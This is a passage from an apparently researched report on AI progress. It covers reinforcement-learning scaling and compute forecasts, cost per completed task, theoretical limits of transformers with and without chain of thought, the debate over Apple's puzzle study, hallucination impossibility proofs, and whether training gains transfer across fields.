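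The same study found that the lower a model's loss after pre-training, the higher it scored after reinforcement learning, with a correlation between −0.93 and −0.99. In the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, lower loss also went with a higher estimated ceiling. If this holds for large models, a developer can raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning by improving the base model. Another study, *Predictable GRPO* (2026), derives a three-phase curve from the way the GRPO algorithm works, and the curve fits the rewards of three models well, including the levelling off.

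Companies with larger models report log-linear gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes them on training problems, with one attempt and with 16, along with steady improvement on problems outside the training set. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports them over thousands of steps for a trillion-parameter model. Both companies had an interest in showing smooth progress. Meta also plotted its results against training steps, which can make the trend look better than it would against computation, because a step takes more computation as the model's answers get longer. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 75 per cent more steps took nearly 100 per cent more computation.

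These reports are good evidence that reinforcement learning hadn't reached a ceiling in those runs, but they don't show how far the trends would continue. Microsoft's finished model scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, so its score on that exam can rise by at most 3 percentage points, however much more the model could learn.

### Did growth in reinforcement learning slow down in 2026?

In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the computation used for reasoning training would soon reach the limits of the overall computing budget. OpenAI had increased this computation tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, while total training computation was growing only about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training became a large part of the total, its growth would have to slow to the same rate.

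Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10²³ calculations, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶, a gap of at least 170 times, or 2.2 tenfold increases. If developers increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold every three to five months, they would close the gap in 7 to 11 months, so Epoch AI expected the slowdown within about a year, probably by 2026.

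The forecast's starting point was uncertain. Epoch AI put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20 per cent of the cost of pre-training its base model. DeepSeek later disclosed that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a closely related model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.75 per cent of the pre-training computation according to Khatri and colleagues. Some reasoning models needed far less because their developers first trained them on solutions from other reasoning models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, used under 0.01 per cent. But because growth is so fast, a fivefold error in the starting point shifts the forecast by only two to four months.

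The limited evidence fits the first half of the prediction. xAI's chart showed the two stages using equal computation in July 2025, earlier than Epoch AI expected. The analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the leading companies were focusing on increasing computation for reinforcement learning and were getting major gains from it. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI services, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was spent pre-training the base model. The post claims the same for the leading laboratories but gives a clear figure only for Cursor.

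Nobody has published the growth rate since then, so the predicted slowdown remains unconfirmed. It would cut growth from three tenfold increases in computation a year (one every four months) to about 0.6 (fourfold growth a year). At OpenAI's old AIME slope of about 16 points per tenfold increase, the yearly gain from extra computation would fall from about 48 points to 10.

New models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before it, so progress did not slow nearly that much. Either reinforcement learning kept growing faster than Epoch AI expected, or something else made up the difference, such as better training methods and base models.

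The supply of chips is a more distant limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects this trend to continue through 2026 but thinks the top companies could have a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production.

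### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord allowed for "another jump or two", and the models of 2026 have already made roughly two, perhaps a little more. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 13 points from o1-mini to GPT-5, a period that by Ord's account included two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. They rose by another 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in just over a year.

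This doesn't refute his forecast, which was about cheap gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI says Astra took its largest training run, and his arithmetic implies a high cost. The real test will be whether models keep improving at this pace in 2027 and 2028, when each further tenfold increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run several times.

His broader conclusion looks weaker. He wrote that pre-training had stalled and that the industry might be losing its ability to turn computation into intelligence, which would leave longer reasoning as the main way forward. But OpenAI has since resumed training new base models, and longer reasoning can't explain Astra's gains on tests it had to answer without a chain of thought.

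### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of a longer chain of thought. Ord used data from Epoch AI to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it probably came from. With chains of thought of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using chains of thought about 30 times as long.

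In his examples, scores often rise from 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more inference compute, particularly on tests of reasoning. If an answer costs 1 cent when the model scores 20 per cent, it costs $1 when the model scores 80 per cent. Some models level off earlier on some tests, and extra thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Whether scores level off also depends on the harness, as Astra's two sets of results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so it is hard to sum up a model's ability in one number. METR (2026) discusses two options. An evaluator can report the score at a very high level of spending, but that score has no clear meaning if scores never level off. The evaluator can instead report how much spending it takes to reach a chosen score, but this gives no result for a model that never reaches it.

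Developers also train models to think more briefly. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalised it for long thinking. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by thinking longer again. Meta also runs several agents in parallel on hard problems, which gives better results for a similar wait, but every agent uses computation, so the results aren't necessarily cheaper.

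### The price of a completed task

A user who can recognise a correct result cares about the average cost per success, including failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, that average is c/p. A short attempt that costs $2 and works 20 per cent of the time averages $10 per success, while a longer one that costs $6 and works 80 per cent of the time averages $7.50. The longer attempt is cheaper per success here, but if it cost $20, each success would cost $25 and short attempts would be cheaper. More reasoning can even lower the total cost, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

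The cost of a task also falls quickly once a model can do it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true saving may be smaller.

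New tasks may be becoming too expensive even as prices for old ones fall. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord found moderate evidence from METR's tasks that the cost of using frontier models to do an hour's worth of human work was rising exponentially. If so, rapid growth in spending would partly explain the rapid growth in time horizons.

An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It divided the cost of the model's work by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. At each model's 50 per cent time horizon, this ratio had not increased from one frontier model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Under this finding, a model can still cost ten times as much to run on a ten-hour task as on a one-hour task, but paying a person would also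 cost ten times as much.

Redwood Research also capped the models' spending on each task at a share of what a person would charge. Under a cap of one thirty-second, which allows $12.50 for a $400 task, time horizons still doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence that growing budgets for each task did not drive the trend, though it reveals less about how much companies spent on training to achieve it. It also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are cheap to score. When a person has to check the work, the price of the completed task should include their time.

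## Are there problems a transformer cannot solve however long it reasons?

Some problems may be impossible for a transformer to solve, however long it reasons. Showing this requires a proof that no choice of parameters gives the right answer, because a low test score can always have another cause. Theorists have proved such limits for transformers that must answer immediately, but most of these limits disappear when the model can write out its steps first.

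### What one pass through the network can compute

A transformer processes every position of its input in parallel, so a longer input increases the amount of computation but not the number of sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can't solve any problem outside a class called TC0. This class contains the problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit, in which simple gates pass their outputs on to other gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a threshold. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets.

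TC0 includes tasks like adding up a long list of numbers or multiplying two very large ones. It probably doesn't include tasks with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the classes just above it, but nearly all complexity theorists believe it is, and the limits below rest on that belief.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating expressions with brackets, such as (7 × (6 + 5) − 4) ÷ 3, and solving sets of linear equations. They used remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. A network with a fixed number of layers can't get every expression right in one pass once the expressions are long enough, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of their length.

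These proofs apply to sufficiently long inputs and to networks that must answer every one correctly, so a real network might still handle every expression that anyone would type. Merrill and Sabharwal also exclude models that read their own earlier output, as language models do whenever they produce more than one token.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them.

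| Swap | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

A model that answers in one pass can't write these rows, but it can merge swaps instead of following them one at a time. Some layers can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next layers can merge the pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging and a million take 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction that uses about four layers per round, so a network with d layers can follow at least 2^((d−9)/4) swaps. Fixed depth still imposes a limit, but in this construction doubling the depth from 40 layers to 80 raises it from about 215 swaps to about 220,000.

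A cleverer shortcut is unlikely to remove the limit. Constant-depth circuits can track four cups, but tracking five is as hard as any problem in the class NC1, whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking task in NC1 can be converted into tracking five cups. If a constant-depth circuit could track five cups through any number of swaps, the constant-depth class TC0 would equal NC1.

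The task becomes easy if the model writes the new row after each swap. To write row 1,001, it needs only row 1,000 and the next swap. The work per row doesn't grow, so the same small network can keep going for as long as it has room to write.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) by training small transformers on random rearrangements of five objects. The networks solved the task when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing.

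The written rows also give a network more to learn from, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading their predictions back. These networks didn't solve the task well either, so the advantage came from feeding each step into the next.

### What written steps add

In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of reasoning steps a transformer writes changes which problems it can solve.

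| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory; no known example where the steps help |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups |
| About n² | Also whether one point in a network of one-way streets leads to another |
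| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row covers the class P, which contains most calculations that people consider practical, including solving linear equations. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Li and colleagues used a similar idea with circuits. Each token records the output of one gate, attention looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network computes the result.

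Feng and colleagues designed a transformer with only five layers that can work through arithmetic expressions of any length in ordinary mathematical notation, and one with four that solves linear equations.

The same argument works beyond polynomial time. If a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens, then with no limit on how long it reasons, it can solve any problem that a computer can solve. The only problems it cannot solve are those that no computer can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop.

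This answer depends on several idealisations:

- The numbers inside the network gain digits as the text gets longer. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits or fewer. Li and colleagues proved a similar result with fixed precision, but they allowed a different network for each input length.
- Attention can give exactly zero weight to positions it doesn't need. The formula in the first section always leaves them a little.
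- The network rescales its vectors in a slightly more flexible way than usual, and a position can't attend to itself.
- The model never runs out of room to write.

The last assumption matters most in practice. A problem stated in 1,000 tokens that takes n² steps would need a million tokens, almost four times the cap on Qwen4-Max's chain of thought, and one that takes n³ steps would need a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable. A harness that saves notes and starts a fresh context can give the model more room to reason, but the extra tokens still cost money.

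The proofs also assume that the model can look back at any earlier token, which many 2026 models restrict. Feng and colleagues showed that recurrent networks of constant size, which carry forward a fixed-size summary, can't solve either of their tasks in the same written format. A model made only of linear-attention layers might have a similar problem, which is another reason to keep some ordinary attention. A model with sparse attention has to select the right earlier tokens as well as use them correctly.

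Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits in a single pass. A design that gives up a little of this parallelism might avoid them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) showed that a modified state-space model could learn to combine permutations with only one layer, while remaining about as easy to run in parallel as other state-space designs. The paper left open whether this would work in a large language model. If it did, the model could track the cups without writing anything down, which would save tokens. In principle, this wouldn't make any new problem solvable, because a transformer can already solve this one in writing.

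### What trained models learn to do

A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each sequence length, so their experiment doesn't show that a network learns a rule it can apply to longer sequences. Feng and colleagues did test longer expressions and reported that their networks generalised well. But *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that the increase in length was small, from 15 numbers in training to 18 in the test.

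Theory predicts poorly which tasks a transformer will learn to do on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two nearly identical tasks. In one, the transformer has to recognise strings made by repeating the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and in the other the blocks are "ab" and "aabb". Transformers can handle longer strings much better on one of these tasks than on the other, and earlier theory doesn't explain why. They can also learn some tasks that several theories had placed beyond their limits, because those theories assumed a more restricted transformer.

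Large models can fall far short of what their architecture allows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named a series of those words and asked for the sum of their numbers. When models had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer can in principle add far longer lists in one pass.

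Written steps seem to help most where the theory predicts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted benchmarks by whether they needed many steps in sequence, and found that chain of thought helped only on those that did. This evidence is weaker than the experiments with cups, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with input length. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with no such growth, so assigning it to a class is partly a judgement.

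*Debugging code world models* (2026) cites several studies in which transformers that succeed on short sequences fail on longer ones. It also describes a harder version of the cup test, written as a program that rearranges five variables. Failing such a test shows a gap in what the model has learned, but it would be evidence of an architectural limit only if the model had no way to write down the intermediate values.

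### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models have a fundamental limit came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

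The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. For comparison, they ran DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their token limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took these results to suggest a fundamental limit on how far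 reasoning models can scale.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) soon followed as a reply, and its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out long answers. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks, 4,095 for 12 and more than a million for 20. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens the models had. The prompt told them to write the complete list of moves while thinking and again in the answer, so even a 12-disk solution might not have fitted.

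Apple's team responded by removing all towers with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the collapse began at seven or eight disks. By the same estimate, writing out the 8-disk solution twice takes about 5,000 tokens, so lack of space can't explain the failure there.

The sudden collapse is less surprising given that each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant, fairly small error rate can make the success rate drop sharply. R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles and almost none with 9 disks. A model that got each move right 99.33 per cent of the time and could not fix mistakes would solve about 43 per cent of 7-disk puzzles, 18 per cent with 8 disks and 3 per cent with 9.

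That explanation is incomplete, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but made more than 100 correct moves on a 10-disk one, so its error rate seems to depend on the puzzle's size. The reply suggests that models have some awareness of their output limits. If so, a model might abandon the full procedure when the answer would be very long, which could also explain the shorter chains of thought.

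The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and Apple's revised paper leaves those cases out. But the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which is a stronger result because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few larger versions of the puzzle during training. If so, the failure would be due to training data, which fits the reply's point that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

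The reply also recommended accepting other forms of answer. One such form is a program, which needs only a few lines for the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, it uses the same procedure to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then repeats the procedure to move the n − 1 back on top. A computer can then print the million moves for 20 disks without a mistake. Apple's team argued that allowing tools would reveal nothing about reasoning, because models have probably seen such programs in training. That is a fair reason to test models without tools. But a person who wants the puzzle solved can use the program, so the result without tools doesn't limit what a model can do with them.

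None of the arguments on either side shows that the architecture caused the collapse, and for the Tower of Hanoi it almost certainly didn't. In the shortest solution, the move's number determines which disk moves. Disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered move, and in general the disk's number is one more than the number of times 2 divides the move's number. A similar rule determines which pegs the disk moves between. A transformer can therefore represent the whole solution without tracking the disks' positions.

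Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. In the word-adding test by Sinha and colleagues, R1 completed just over 100 steps with its chain of thought, while GPT-5 completed 2,176, more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. These tasks differ from Apple's, so we can't infer from them the size at which a current model would fail on Apple's puzzles. But the results suggest that the collapse points of early 2025 are not fixed.

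### Do small errors doom long tasks?

An older argument uses the same arithmetic as the 8-disk puzzle. In a 2023 debate, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", referring to models that generate each token from the ones before it. He argued that every step carries some risk of error, and that over a long answer the risks add up until failure is nearly certain.

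If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired, then the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate per step has even odds of success (s = 0.5) at about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate has them at about 693.

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue almost the opposite, that scores on short tasks can look flat while models make rapid progress on long ones. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length. Task length can therefore keep doubling, as METR's time horizons have done, with smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, from 99 per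 cent to 99.5 and then to 99.75.

The pessimistic conclusion also requires that mistakes are permanent. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and repairing the mistake. In the long run, the model is on track about 95 per cent of the time (0.20/(0.01 + 0.20)), whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. Without repair, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is about 0.004 per cent. Correction breaks the assumption of independence because what happens at each step now depends on whether an earlier step went wrong.

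The original arithmetic still applies to mistakes that can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A model may also fail to detect its mistake, or continue reasoning as if it were correct.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors can make further errors more likely. In one version of their test, each model received one word per turn and had to keep a running total without thinking first. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more often the model's answer at that turn was wrong.

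With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect at turn 100, so conversation length wasn't their main problem. But wrong answers in the history still affected them. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their earlier thinking wasn't in the conversation, so they worked out each turn afresh. Removing old turns also helped the models that didn't think.

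Autoregressive models also differ widely in the length of task they can complete. With thinking, and a required success rate of 80 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions in one turn, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini's about one in 540. Generating text one token at a time can't explain this 18-fold difference, since all four models do that.

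Architecture may still affect the error rate. Qwen3-Next, which combines linear and ordinary attention, outperformed some larger models that use only ordinary attention, though differences in training could also explain this. The test used by Sinha and colleagues, adding numbers from a list, is much simpler than real work, where a model has to choose among many possible actions. They describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

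### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Another set of impossibility results concerns hallucination, which usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a broader definition. It assumes a function that gives the correct output for every input, and counts any difference between the model's output and the function's as a hallucination.

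Their proof uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in the theory of computation. A simplified version lists the states a model passes through in training as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and every possible question as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. It defines the correct answer to question sᵢ as the first text, ordered by length and then alphabetically, that none of the states h₁ to hᵢ gives as its answer to that question. State h₅ is then wrong about s₅ and every later question. Every other state is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onwards, so no amount of training produces a state that is always right.

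The argument applies to any system whose output a computer can calculate, even a database or a pocket calculator, because it doesn't depend on attention, layers or next-token prediction. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers is one that no model can fully match, and notes that the result holds for any neural network architecture, algorithm or training data. Such a proof can't show that transformers are near their limits, because it would also apply to any successor that runs on a computer.

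The correct answers in the proof are also artificial, because the proof constructs them to contradict the model. No such construction forces a model to be wrong about the capital of France. There are natural questions that no computer can always answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop, but they are a small part of what people ask.

Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that gave a wrong answer to one question of each possible length would make infinitely many errors, yet a user might never come across one. The 2025 paper argues that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible even though the number of hallucinations remains infinite.

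The proofs can count "I don't know" as a hallucination. In the version by Xu and colleagues, it is one whenever it differs from the single correct answer. The later theorem allows several acceptable answers to each question. But if "I don't know" were always acceptable, a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false. The answer must therefore count as an error for infinitely many questions.

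Admitting ignorance isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word. A program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether other programs will stop can avoid being wrong, although it will sometimes be unhelpful. The theorems rule out only a model that answers every question correctly and completely. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from them that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. But the proofs don't rule out eliminating false statements presented as fact, since a model could in principle decline to answer whenever it isn't sure. How well a model can tell when it isn't sure depends on what it has learned, which these proofs don't cover.

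## Do gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to other work?

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the attempts. If a model improves only at the kinds of task it practises, a company that wants it to draft contracts, plan deliveries and write nursing notes has to build tasks and a checker for each. Progress would then stop when companies ran out of tasks they could build or afford, even if the network could learn much more. If gains carry over, practice in a few fields where programs can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, could improve the model's work in many others.

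### One general ability or many separate ones?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post published after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, examines this pattern with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that best captures what is left, and so on. If three models scored 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 25, 45 and 65 on another, one number per model would fully describe the scores on both, whereas unrelated tests would each need their own number.

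In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office software for their general level, but weak at interpreting video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so the post calls this component "Claudiness".

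The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. If a company hired one team to improve its models' spreadsheet work and another to improve their geometry, the two scores would rise together every year even if gains in one skill didn't carry over to the other.

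The second component leads the author to slightly favor the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author calls this "not very strong evidence". The analysis also filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Claude's weakness in mathematics didn't last, since Claude Fable 5 later beat GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath Tier 4. That gain may have come from more mathematics training, or it may have been part of a general improvement.

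### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Experiments can show more clearly than correlations whether gains carry over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and the other by imitating solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B (supervised fine-tuning). On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the base model scored 29.7 per cent, the reinforcement-learning copy 40.6 and the supervised copy 21.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the scores in the same order were 69.2, 70.0 and 42.3.

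In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues published a similar comparison using problems from the same collection, and added Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The table shows the change from the starting model, in percentage points, after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, RL (Huan) | Qwen, RL (Cheng) | Gemma, RL (Cheng) | Qwen, supervised (Cheng) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
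| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 | +7.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 |

The newer results are much less encouraging. On 11 tests outside mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on six and lowered it on five. It raised Gemma's score on two and lowered it on nine. Gemma is a weak test of transfer, though, because its score on the MATH500 problems rose only from 80.9 to 82.9, so there was little improvement to carry over.

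Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they scored the starting model. On ACPBench, Huan and colleagues scored the Qwen base model at 10.7 per cent, while Cheng and colleagues scored it at 54.3. After reinforcement learning, the models scored 65.4 and 66.1 respectively. The first study therefore measured a gain of about 55 points and the second a gain of about 12. The larger gain probably includes a lot of learning to answer in the expected format.

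The score drops after supervised training may also exaggerate how much the model forgot. Its score on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions fell to exactly zero, so the model must have stopped giving answers that the scoring program accepts. Cheng and colleagues also used a learning rate 50 times as high for supervised training as for reinforcement learning, so larger changes to the parameters could explain some of the damage. Still, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning does less harm than supervised training outside mathematics, although its gains there are limited.

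Why would mathematics help with some tasks and hurt others? Cheng and colleagues argue that training changes which strategy a model tries first. One programming problem asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that stand at least a given distance apart in a list. Half of the base model's 16 attempts used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to examine. After training on mathematics alone, all 16 did. In the simplest version of their theory, with one training problem, the odds of choosing a strategy that works on that problem change on a new task as follows:

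new odds = old odds × (factor by which the odds rose in training)^c

Here c measures how similarly the network represents the two tasks. Suppose training raises the odds of a strategy on the first task from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. With c at 0.5, the odds on the new task rise by a factor of 4, so if the model used the strategy there 20 per cent of the time, it now uses it 50 per cent of the time. Its performance on the new task improves if the strategy suits that task and worsens otherwise. The derivation assumes a far simpler system than a transformer, so it can explain how both effects arise but can't predict a real model's score.

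### From checked answers to conversation

None of these tests involves work where quality is a matter of judgement. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included such work in *Where and What to Reward?* and varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts per run. In some runs, a program or a small checking model compared the final answer with a reference. In others, a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between answers, scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons the model won on two tests of open-ended requests.

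| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics carried over almost fully to programming. It also improved conversation a great deal, but the gains levelled off far below those from training on conversation. Adding more checkable questions didn't help. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many such questions won only 30.3 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

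Surprisingly, practice on conversation (bottom row) raised the mathematics score as much as practice on mathematics did. Most of what these short runs taught therefore can't have been specific to mathematics. The reward model may give higher scores to sound reasoning, or reinforcement learning of almost any kind may bring out skills the base model already had. Practice on mathematics still gave slightly better results on the hardest problems, with 14.3 per cent on AIME compared with 11.7 per cent for practice on conversation.

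Each run took only about three hours on eight GPUs, so the much longer training of commercial models may teach more that is specific to one field. Another model judged the conversations, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. But when Yin and colleagues corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, training on conversation still scored higher, 77.0 to 62.8.

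Transfer between checkable fields is also uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four fields and tested them in the others. Nine of the 12 pairings improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped in every other field, but training on other fields did little for writing database queries in SQL. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference when one model trained on several fields at once, so a developer who has to train each field directly can do so without losing much in the others.

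### Rubrics graded by another model

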